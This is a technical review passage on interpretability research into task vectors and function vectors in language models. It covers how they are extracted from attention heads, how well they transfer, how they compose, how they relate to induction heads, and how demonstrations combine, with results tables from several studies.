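Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. Its truthfulness on the other questions, which concerned unrelated facts, rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia or search questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. But TruthfulQA questions are often about things that aren't true, and the model may have learned to answer "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered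 it to 31%, so training on TruthfulQA did affect answers to the separate set, but this doesn't show whether the model learned a truthful persona or a more superficial habit.

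## Task vectors and function vectors: extraction and transfer

In Joshi and colleagues' persona experiments, small models inferred from a few equations what kind of agent had written them. In-context learning requires a similar inference, because the model has to work out the task from demonstrations that never name it. In 2023, two groups independently extracted vectors that encode the inferred task. Hendel and colleagues used the whole activation at the end of the prompt, while Todd, Li and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, summed the outputs of a few attention heads. Both kinds of vector can make a model perform a task without demonstrations in its prompt, though they work much better for some tasks than others.

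### Compressing the demonstrations

Hendel and colleagues write their hypothesis, that early layers compress the demonstrations into a task vector and later layers apply it to the query, as

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

Here T is the model, S the set of demonstrations, x the query and θ the task vector. In the experiments, A consists of the first L layers at the last arrow, and f of the remaining layers.

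A has to work without the query and f without the demonstrations, although every layer has access to both in an ordinary run. The patching experiment described earlier ensures this by using the dummy query "Plum" in the first run and no demonstrations in the second. (Blocking the early layers' attention to the query, instead of using a dummy, gave poor results.)

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks with one-token answers in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They chose the layer L for each model using separate data, and a middle layer always worked best. With the task vector, the models kept about 80–90% of their normal in-context accuracy. Without demonstrations or a vector, they reached only 10–20%. The table gives accuracies for some of the tasks in LLaMA-13B.

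| Task | Example | Neither | Task vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | a → b | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Past tense | go → went | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Capital city | France → Paris | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Last letter in a list | a,b,c → c | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| French to English | bonjour → hello | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Previous letter | b → a | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

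The vector matched ordinary prompting on the first three tasks and lost about a quarter to a third of the accuracy on the others. The largest losses were in smaller models. In Pythia-2.8B, accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation fell from 0.76 with demonstrations to 0.26 with the vector.

If θ represents the task, it should not depend much on the specific words in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues computed 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA-7B, using different demonstrations and dummy queries each time. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks.

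These experiments remove the demonstrations from the second run, so they don't show whether a model relies on the vector when the prompt also contains demonstrations. To test this, Hendel and colleagues kept the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector for another.

| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no patch | Accuracy on the vector's task, with patch |
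|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capital letter | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last letter in a list | First letter in a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The vector mostly overrode the demonstrations, although the later layers could still attend to them. The verb pair is the strongest evidence, since the models almost never produce an "-ing" form without demonstrations. The list pair is weaker evidence because the LLaMA models already pick the first letter 77% to 96% of the time with no demonstrations, so the patch may have worked partly by erasing the demonstrated task.

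### Choosing heads by their causal effect

A whole activation contains information besides the task. Todd and colleagues started from a similar vector, the average activation at the last token of many antonym prompts. When they added it at layer 12 of GPT-J, the model gave the right antonym for 24.3% of new words without any demonstrations. They then used a five-step method to look for a more effective vector in the attention heads, since only heads can move information from the demonstrations to the end of the prompt.

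1. For each head h and task t, average the head's output at the last token over many prompts that the model answers correctly. Call this average ā(h, t).
2. Make uninformative prompts by shuffling the outputs of the demonstrations, as in "hot: slow, fast: cold, big:".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt p, replace the output of one head with ā(h, t), and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer y:

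   CIE(h, p) = P(y | p, with ā(h, t) in head h) − P(y | p)

4. Average this causal indirect effect over all shuffled prompts and tasks. The result is the head's average indirect effect, AIE(h).
5. Let H be the set of heads with the highest AIE. The function vector for task t is the sum of their average outputs:

   v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), summed over the heads h in H

For example, if the model gives "small" a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.06. The shuffled prompt has the same format and much the same vocabulary as a normal one, so a head that carries only information about format and vocabulary should have little effect.

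Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The same heads serve every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. In GPT-J, these heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations. Some behave like induction heads, which continue repeated patterns.

Todd and colleagues added the vector to the activation at the last token, at a layer about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracies in per cent on six tasks (antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, French translation, past tenses and plurals).

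| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | With vector | No demonstrations | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures cover only queries the model answers correctly when given ten examples. So 57.5% is the share of GPT-J's few-shot ability that the vector recovers, and accuracy on all queries could be lower. Todd and colleagues report similar results without this filter. But in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted every query and measured 35.2% for antonyms in GPT-J, against 48.2% in the original paper. Other differences between the experiments may also contribute to the gap.

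On 34 further tasks, accuracy without demonstrations was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. The average activation reached only 9.5% on the six main tasks in GPT-J. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the average activation, because Todd and colleagues added both vectors at layer 9, and the average activation for antonyms had done well at layer 12. Even so, the function vector for antonyms was about twice as accurate as the average activation had been at layer 12.

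*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) selected attention heads separately for each task and found that function vectors behave much like task vectors. Both tended to work only when extracted at certain tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. In Gemma 3 models, however, the researchers could not get function vectors to make the model perform a task without demonstrations.

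### Transfer to other prompts

A vector that represents a task abstractly should work in formats other than that of its own demonstrations. Todd and colleagues tested this in GPT-J with 20 other formats, which used different prefixes and separators. With no demonstrations in the prompt, accuracy averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. The results varied a lot between formats, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points.

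They also inserted the antonym vector into ordinary sentences and checked whether the right antonym appeared in the next five tokens.

| Sentence, with x standing for the word | Without vector (%) | With vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5 | 55.2 |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0 | 61.1 |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4 | 52.7 |

In the last sentence, the vector often overrode an explicit request for the opposite relation. The vector for capital cities had a similar effect. After "When you think of Netherlands,", GPT-J normally continued with tulips and windmills, but with the vector it wrote "you think of Amsterdam".

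The French vector sometimes made GPT-J continue in French after it had translated the requested word. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector captures more than the demonstrated task. A simpler explanation is that they added the vector again at every new token, which would keep pushing the model towards French.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested transfer on a larger scale, with 12 tasks, eight wordings of each and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The vectors are differences between average activations with and without demonstrations, which makes them closer to the averages Todd and colleagues started from than to their final method. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, antonym accuracy was 74% both on the wording that supplied the vector and on the seven others. Accuracy was lower on the other wordings for past tenses (79%, down from 89%) and Spanish translation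 (66%, down from 83%). Changing the style, such as from a question to a formula, affected transfer no more than changing the wording within a style.

This test is easier than it appears because all of Nadaf's wordings name the task, as in "The opposite of hot is", so the vector only has to strengthen a request already in the prompt. Nadaf also reports accuracy at the best layer and strength, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

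*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) varied the prompts more and found that function vectors also carry information about the prompts' format and language. Vectors from French prompts made larger models more likely to answer in French, for instance with a French antonym. Vectors from multiple-choice prompts made them more likely to produce an opening bracket. Vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French words almost as strongly as those from French prompts did, so the vectors seem to contain a general signal for a foreign language.

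This is a predictable result of the method. Shuffled prompts help select heads that matter for the task, but the function vector includes everything those heads write, whether or not it concerns the task. Such vectors can still transfer well between similar prompts in one language, as in Todd and colleagues' tests.

### Decoding a function vector

One way to interpret a vector is to treat it as the model's final activation and convert it into next-token probabilities. With task vectors, the most probable tokens sometimes describe the task. In LLaMA-13B, those for the French-to-English vector included "English" and "translate", although neither word occurred in the prompt. The corresponding vector in Pythia-12B gave only common words and single letters.

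Function vectors in GPT-J often decode to possible answers. The vector for capital cities gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for plurals gave "cards" and "stocks". The antonym vector gave words related to opposition, such as "negate" and "counterpart", but the French vector gave mostly nonsense.

A vector could help a model name capital cities simply by raising the scores of all capitals equally. The model might then pick the right one because "Netherlands" already makes "Amsterdam" more likely than "Moscow". Todd and colleagues tested how much of the original vector's effect such vocabulary information explains by constructing new vectors that decode to the same probabilities, either for the 100 most likely tokens or for all 50,000. The table gives accuracies in per cent for prompts without demonstrations.

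| Task | Function vector | Matches top 100 tokens | Matches all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| Plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |
| Antonym | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| French translation | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Capitalisation | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |

The top words alone account for much of the effect for capital cities but almost none of it for antonyms, French translation and capitalisation, so the vectors for those three tasks must contain something else. The last column is harder to interpret, because 50,000 scores should largely determine the direction of a GPT-J activation vector, which has only 4,096 numbers. The remaining losses may come from imperfect matching or from differences in vector length, which the model's final normalisation hides.

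Adding a function vector has a large effect in the early and middle layers, but the effect drops sharply in the late ones. If the vector worked only by raising the scores of certain words, it should work about as well near the end, because the residual stream carries an added vector forward from any layer to the output. A fixed change to the final scores would also favour the same words after every query, while an antonym vector has to produce "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big". Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers nonlinear computation in later layers, which combines it with the query.

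Nadaf's results fit this explanation. Even vectors that gave over 90% accuracy decoded to incoherent tokens. On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct outputs, depending on the model. These vectors worked best in early layers, where activations may encode words differently than in the final layer. But correcting for such differences raised the overall average only from 1.8% to 2.3%.

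### Adding and subtracting tasks

If a function vector represents a task, vectors for simple tasks might combine into a vector for a more complex one. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for three tasks:

- First-Copy, which repeats the first item (Italy)
- First-Capital, which gives the capital of the first item (Rome)
- Last-Copy, which repeats the last item (France)

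They then computed

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

Suppose each vector is the sum of one part that specifies which item to select and another that specifies what to do with it. The right-hand side is then (last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy), which leaves last + capital. Adding this vector to the model's hidden states while it processes this list should produce "Paris".

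In GPT-J, the composed vector was correct for 60% of all lists, compared with 32% for a ten-example prompt. The same arithmetic gave mixed results on other tasks. The table compares the composed vector with a ten-example prompt and with a function vector extracted directly from demonstrations of the combined task. These figures count every query, unlike the earlier results.

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
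|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capital first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Product to company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| French translation | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Composition fails on Last-Antonym, with an accuracy of 0.07, but GPT-J also does poorly on this task when given ten examples. French translation is a clearer failure of composition because the composed vector does worse than both the extracted vector and ordinary prompting. GPT-J does well on past tenses and plurals when given examples, but the composed vector recovers only about a third of that ability.

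The composed vector still beat the extracted one in six of these seven tasks, though by only 0.01 for plurals. A plausible reason is that GPT-J represents the simple tasks more reliably than the combined one. Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it may rely on separate mechanisms, which would explain why the vectors for these two steps can be combined by addition. The failures suggest that this separation is incomplete or depends on the transformation.

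### In-context vectors and learned weights

Sheng Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed a method called in-context vectors. It computes the difference between a model's activations for the output and the input of each demonstration, then takes the first principal component of these differences. The method produces one vector per layer and adds them all while the model processes a new query. Unlike the function vector method, it doesn't require a search for important attention heads.

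Saglam and colleagues kept the average head outputs of function vectors but learned how much weight to give each head. Their vector for layer ℓ and task t is

v(ℓ, t) = Σ ω(h) ā(h, t), summed over all heads h in layer ℓ

GPT-J has only 448 of these weights ω. For each task, gradient descent adjusts them to make the correct answers more likely after shuffled demonstrations, while the model itself stays fixed. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy without demonstrations, in per cent.

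| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vectors | Task vector | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2.3 | 35.2 | 46.4 | 29.6 | 53.5 |
| French translation | 0.0 | 23.4 | 40.2 | 25.4 | 53.5 |
| Landmark to country | 0.0 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 69.9 | 71.1 |
| Person to occupation | 0.0 | 4.3 | 17.2 | 8.1 | 36.3 |
| Find the place name | 6.6 | 37.9 | 26.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |

Learned weights did best on 14 of the 15 tasks in the full comparison. In-context vectors also beat function vectors on 14 tasks, though several of those differences are within the margin of error. Saglam and colleagues attribute the strength of in-context vectors to using a different vector at each layer, a feature they share with learned weights.

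The comparison also favours learned weights because Saglam and colleagues used 10,000 examples and about 120,000 training steps for each language task, far more than the other methods need. Their results show that average head outputs contain more usable task information than an equally weighted sum of a few heads captures, but not that their method would be the best choice when only a few demonstrations are available.

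Saglam and colleagues also tested small GPT-2 models that other researchers had trained to infer numerical functions from examples. The older methods did poorly on these models. Function vectors helped somewhat with linear functions, and in-context vectors made predictions worse. But the test used prompts longer than any in the models' training, to disrupt normal in-context learning. A vector had to compensate for unfamiliar token positions as well as convey the function, so these failures may be weak evidence of how well it represents the task.

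### Matching the effect of demonstrations

Accuracy is an indirect measure of whether a vector replaces the demonstrations. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, instead compare the model's predictions in the two cases:

d = average over queries x of KL(P(· | x, demonstrations) ‖ P(· | x, vector))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The measure requires no labels for the test queries. For four existing methods, vectors with a lower d were generally more accurate, and most correlations exceeded 0.6 in absolute value.

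Kwon and colleagues then designed a method to make d small. They ran the model on 256 unlabelled queries, both with and without 30 demonstrations, and found a matrix W that predicts how the demonstrations change the final activation. For a new query, the vector is

v(x) = W h(x)

where h(x) is the final activation without demonstrations. They compared the methods on eight text classification datasets, including sentiment and news topics. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

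| Method | LLaMA-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| Function vector | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| Task vector | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| Matrix W | 79.5 | 75.5 |
| 30 demonstrations | 83.0 | 82.7 |

Function vectors barely helped here, though they had a large effect on word tasks. Part of the reason may be that Kwon and colleagues considered only the probabilities of the permitted labels. That measure leaves out any gain from steering the model toward the right kind of answer, which was a large part of the benefit for capital cities.

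The matrix does much better, but unlike a single task vector, it produces a vector that changes with the query. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that an ordinary task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations, which would limit the mappings it can convey. The matrix also acts on the final layer, after which the model only converts activations into probabilities. So it can't trigger further computation as a function vector does, and W itself has to correct the prediction for each query.

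This may also explain the results of transferring a correction between models. Kwon and colleagues computed the correction from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's average accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 73.6% when it used its own correction. But on TREC, a set of questions to classify by type, its accuracy fell from 84.3% to 71.2%. The larger model was also worse than the smaller one on TREC when both had demonstrations. The method therefore seems to transfer the larger model's predictions, including its weaknesses, which it could do even if the two models represented the task differently.

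### Deviation from corpus averages

The search for important heads is expensive, because it requires a separate run for each head on many shuffled prompts. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replace it with a comparison to ordinary text. From a large corpus, they estimate how much attention each head usually pays from one token to another and what it usually copies. This gives a prediction of what head h writes at a colon. Their vector for the head is

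r(h) = average output at the last colon of the task's prompts − output predicted from the corpus

They select the ten heads with the longest vectors r(h) and sum those vectors. Once they have the corpus estimate, this method needs one run per prompt and no shuffled demonstrations.

The two methods choose heads differently and add up different quantities, so Adler and colleagues tested all four combinations. The table gives Gemma-2-2B's accuracy without demonstrations on 120 test queries per task.

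| Task | Causal heads, average output | Causal heads, deviation | Deviating heads, average output | Deviating heads, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital city | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Language of a country | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| French translation | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

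The first column gives results for the original function vector, and the last gives results for the new method. The new method did better on four tasks but failed almost completely on capital cities and currencies, so although it takes less compute, it is not a reliable replacement in this model. In GPT-J, the two methods selected many of the same heads and had about the same accuracy.

The middle columns suggest that subtracting the corpus prediction is a more useful improvement. With heads chosen by their causal effect, it helped on five tasks and made no difference on the sixth, perhaps because these heads also write something unrelated to the task at every colon. With the other heads, subtraction never helped. The two selections shared only two or three of their ten heads, yet both produced accurate vectors for antonyms and past tenses, so a function vector doesn't seem to require one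 particular set of heads.

In GPT-2 small, the deviation vector conveyed only the kind of answer. With the vector for capital cities, the model named a capital in response to all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. When Adler and colleagues decoded the vector from the best head, capitals that had not appeared in any prompt also ranked high, so the vector had captured the category and not just the examples. This is a case of the simple mechanism described earlier, except that GPT-2 small could not pick the right member of the category.

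### Visual relations

Function vectors also work in models that process images. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) gave OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL a picture and the name of one object in it. The models had to name a second object that stood in a certain relation to the first, such as above it or to its left, and could infer the relation only from examples. Fu and colleagues selected the ten heads with the largest causal effect for each relation, which they measured using examples with mismatched objects instead of shuffled words.

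The extracted vectors brought modest gains. In Qwen3-VL, accuracy on artificial scenes with objects not used to build the vectors was 23.3% with a function vector and 21.3% with four examples. Fu and colleagues then trained the vectors on 1,000 labelled scenes while keeping the model fixed, and accuracy rose to 72.2%. In OpenFlamingo, training raised accuracy only from 11% to 13.6%. The large gain in Qwen3-VL shows that adding one vector can make the model much better at the task, but the model may not compute such a vector from examples, since the trained vector also contains information from the labels.

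They also combined the vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" to express diagonal relations such as "above left". A single example pair (x₁, y₁) determines how much weight each relation t gets:

w(t) = P(y₁ | x₁, v(t)) / Σ P(y₁ | x₁, v(s)), summed over all four relations s

Suppose the correct object gets a probability of 0.30 with the "above" vector, 0.20 with "left", and 0.05 each with "below" and "right". The weights are then about 0.50, 0.33, 0.08 and 0.08, so the combined vector is mostly a mixture of "above" and "left". On new pictures, this approach gave Qwen3-VL an accuracy of 45.1%, compared with 28.7% for four examples of the diagonal relation. In OpenFlamingo, the figures were 16.8% and 8.1%. Any of the vectors might help simply by making the model name an object near the one in the question. Comparing these results with those from an equal mixture of all four vectors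 would show how much of the gain comes from identifying the relation.

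## How a model builds a task vector from examples

A useful function vector requires a few attention heads to extract what the demonstrations have in common. A simpler kind of head, which only continues repeated patterns, once seemed likely to explain in-context learning as a whole.

### Induction heads

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Hill" and later "Mrs" again. An induction head attends from the second "Mrs" to "Hill" and raises the probability of "Hill" as the next token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the next position, so the activation at "Hill" also records that "Mrs" came before it. The induction head then attends to the position whose previous token matches the current one and copies the token at that position.

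The rule works for any tokens, so researchers can use random ones to test whether a head follows it. They give the model the same random sequence twice in a row and measure how strongly the head attends, during the repeat, to the token that followed the current one the first time.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, especially if some of them match similar tokens as well as identical ones. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Most of this difference appeared in a brief phase early in training, just as the heads formed, and removing them from small models greatly reduced it. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

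A model can't solve many of the tasks in research on task vectors by copying from the prompt. For example, the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" doesn't contain the answer, "Cairo", and a head that matched "Egypt" with "Greece" would promote "Athens".

### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They defined each group as the top 2% of heads by the corresponding score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores.

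This correlation can mislead, because removing induction heads also removes some heads that help build function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They replaced the output of each removed head with its average and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. The gap grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

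The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because they are selected for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, while induction heads are selected only for where they attend in random text. However, Yin and Steinhardt tested the heads on tasks they had not used for selection, and the selection method doesn't obviously explain why the gap grows with model size.

Olsson and colleagues' measure gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the difference was smaller in larger models. Much of the disagreement therefore came from using one name for two abilities. Copying helps a model predict later tokens in ordinary text, because names and phrases recur, but it often doesn't help the model perform a demonstrated task.

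*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in three models with up to about 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. One was an ordinary model with 36 layers, one was grown to that depth during training by duplicating layers, and one ran a block of layers twice. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model, both for few-shot tasks and for predicting later tokens. The balance between the two kinds of head therefore depends on how a model acquires its depth as well as on its size.

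Some heads have features of both induction heads and function-vector heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which a model is given examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and must continue the pattern. The heads responsible resemble induction heads, but they carry the function "add one" to the final equals sign instead of copying a token. Each head contributes a different part of the function, and none is a function-vector head.

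Some heads that respond to the task make the correct answer less likely. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three small Pythia models number pairs labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether the sum exceeds 7. Among the heads sensitive to the labels, "writers" supported the correct answer and "cancellers" suppressed it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. In one combination, removing either group alone substantially changed the average preference for the correct label, but removing both left it almost unchanged. Removing many heads at once can therefore have little effect even when some of them have large, opposing effects.

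The roles depend on the task, since one group of cancellers supported correct answers when Wang tested it on antonyms. Accuracy in one of the six combinations was only 55% to begin with, so cancellers may matter less in models that can do the task well.

### From copying to task vectors

Yin and Steinhardt also examined checkpoints from the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger. Many of them had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

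Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy may help heads develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may still copy, and their induction scores may fall because they start doing other things too. The ablations count against this alternative, because removing function-vector heads without high induction scores hurts performance a great deal. But the first explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

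If copying is a necessary step, a model trained with little incentive to copy should not develop function-vector heads. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two models of 1 billion parameters. For one model, the training loss excluded every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the previous token, which was 31.7% of the tokens.

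The altered model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random sequences. On 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, it averaged 19.5% accuracy with five demonstrations, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the demonstrations had the same answer as the query, the altered model did better, at 22.1% compared with 15.1%, so the ordinary model had partly relied on copying answers from the prompt. Function-vector heads still developed in the altered model and still mattered for its accuracy.

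The altered model could still copy to some extent, so weak induction heads might have helped it. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a sudden, strong rise in copying has to come first. It also supports Yin and Steinhardt's distinction between the two measures. The improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens disappeared in the altered model, but both models improved by similar amounts on tokens that neither could predict by copying.

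### How demonstrations combine

Function vectors are usually averages over many prompts, which hide what each demonstration contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, instead sum the outputs of the function-vector heads for a single prompt. To isolate demonstration i, they block attention so that the last token can read only that demonstration and the query, and call the resulting vector vᵢ. They then look for weights that satisfy

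v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where v is the vector from the whole prompt. The weights are the same for a whole batch of prompts, so each one belongs to a position in the prompt and not to a particular example.

In Gemma-2-2B, the weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the actual vector and explained at least 87.5% of its variation. Adding the sum to prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the actual vector's effect on accuracy. These results agree with the conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations.

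This result follows partly from how attention works. A head's output is a weighted average of what it reads from each token. If a head read only the demonstrations, its output would be exactly the average of its outputs for each one alone, weighted by the share of attention each receives. The sum is only approximate because these shares vary between heads and prompts, and because blocking attention in earlier layers changes the inputs to later heads. The more informative finding is that one weight per position works so well despite this variation.

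The demonstrations also affect one another, because each can attend to those before it. When Wang and colleagues blocked this exchange, the weighted sum still fitted well but the weights changed. The effect was clearest in ambiguous prompts. For instance, "put → put" could demonstrate copying or the past tense, while "go → went" can demonstrate only the past tense. In one set of prompts, the three unambiguous demonstrations out of ten received 32% of the attention paid to demonstrations when exchange was blocked and 61% when it was allowed.

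Attention can resolve the ambiguity even though the contributions simply add. In an invented example, each demonstration produces a vector whose first coordinate supports copying and whose second supports the past tense. Ambiguous demonstrations produce (1, 1) and unambiguous ones produce (0, 2).

| Attention to unambiguous demonstrations | Combined vector |
|---|---|
| 32% | 0.68 × (1, 1) + 0.32 × (0, 2) = (0.68, 1.32) |
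| 61% | 0.39 × (1, 1) + 0.61 × (0, 2) = (0.39, 1.61) |

The past tense goes from about twice as strong as copying to about four times as strong.

Exchange could also improve the vector by changing the content that heads read from each demonstration. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by mixing attention weights from a run with exchange and content from a run without it, and the other way round. If F(a, c) is the vector's accuracy, with 1 for exchange and 0 for no exchange, the gain from better attention is

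½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

Suppose accuracy is 40% without exchange, 55% with only the attention changed, 42% with only the content changed and 60% with both changed. Changing the attention adds 15 points on its own and 18 when the content is also changed. The average, 16.5, is attention's share of the 20 points gained, and content accounts for the other 3.5. In Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models, the gain from attention was usually larger and more consistent, while changes in content sometimes made the vector worse.

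In most ambiguous tasks, the demonstrations determined how function-vector heads divided attention among them, while the query mainly affected the total attention they received. These heads therefore seem to attend most to demonstrations that reveal the task, rather than those that resemble the query. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the model finds the most similar example and adapts its answer, at least for these heads. Capitalisation tasks were an exception, because the query also helped determine which demonstrations received the most attention.

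### Task vectors in models trained from scratch

Pretrained models learn so many tasks at once that it is hard to tell why they form task vectors. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead studies small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In one task, each prompt contains pairs of inputs x and outputs w·x, and the model has to infer the hidden list of weights w. A three-layer model formed a usable task vector. When the researchers inserted it into a prompt with no examples, the mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. Ordinary prompting with examples was somewhat more accurate.

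The vector did not form when the prompts had a marker between input and output, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because such a marker has no prior meaning for a model trained from scratch. Vectors were clearest in models of moderate depth, and often after only a few examples. In one four-layer model, they were clearest after about four examples and became less useful as more were added.

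A model can learn a task from examples without forming a good task vector. Eight-layer models could learn from examples, but inserting their task vectors gave accuracy little better than guessing. Deeper models may spread information about the task over several layers, so that no single activation contains enough of it.

Yang and colleagues then added a second term to the training loss:

loss = error with demonstrations + error with only the query and an inserted vector

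With this term, the vector worked almost as well as the demonstrations when it came from a middle or later layer. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed about the same, but the models did better on some unfamiliar ones, such as prompts where the task changed partway through. The benefit was slight on linear regression. A concentrated task vector therefore seems to help mainly when a prompt differs from the training data.

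### Inferring a task and applying it

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a closer link between task vectors and accuracy. They treat in-context learning as inference about a hidden task z. For a finite set of tasks, the probability of answer y to query x after demonstrations D is

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(z | D) P(y | x, z), summed over all tasks z

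In the encoder–decoder account, earlier layers infer the task z from the examples D, which corresponds to P(z | D). Later layers apply the task to the input x to produce the output y, which corresponds to P(y | x, z).

Researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 16 input numbers, of which only four affected the output. There were four possible sets of relevant inputs. A model that identifies the right set can solve the problem from about four examples instead of 16. During training, the activations for one set separated from the rest as the model's error on that set dropped. The activations for the other three sets separated later, again with a drop in error.

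Patching confirmed that the model used this separation. While three of the four sets still shared a cluster, swapping their average activations raised the error only slightly, but patching in an activation from the other cluster raised it sharply. Once all four sets had separated, patching in an activation from any other set raised the error sharply. The model had therefore learned to infer tasks and to treat them differently at about the same time.

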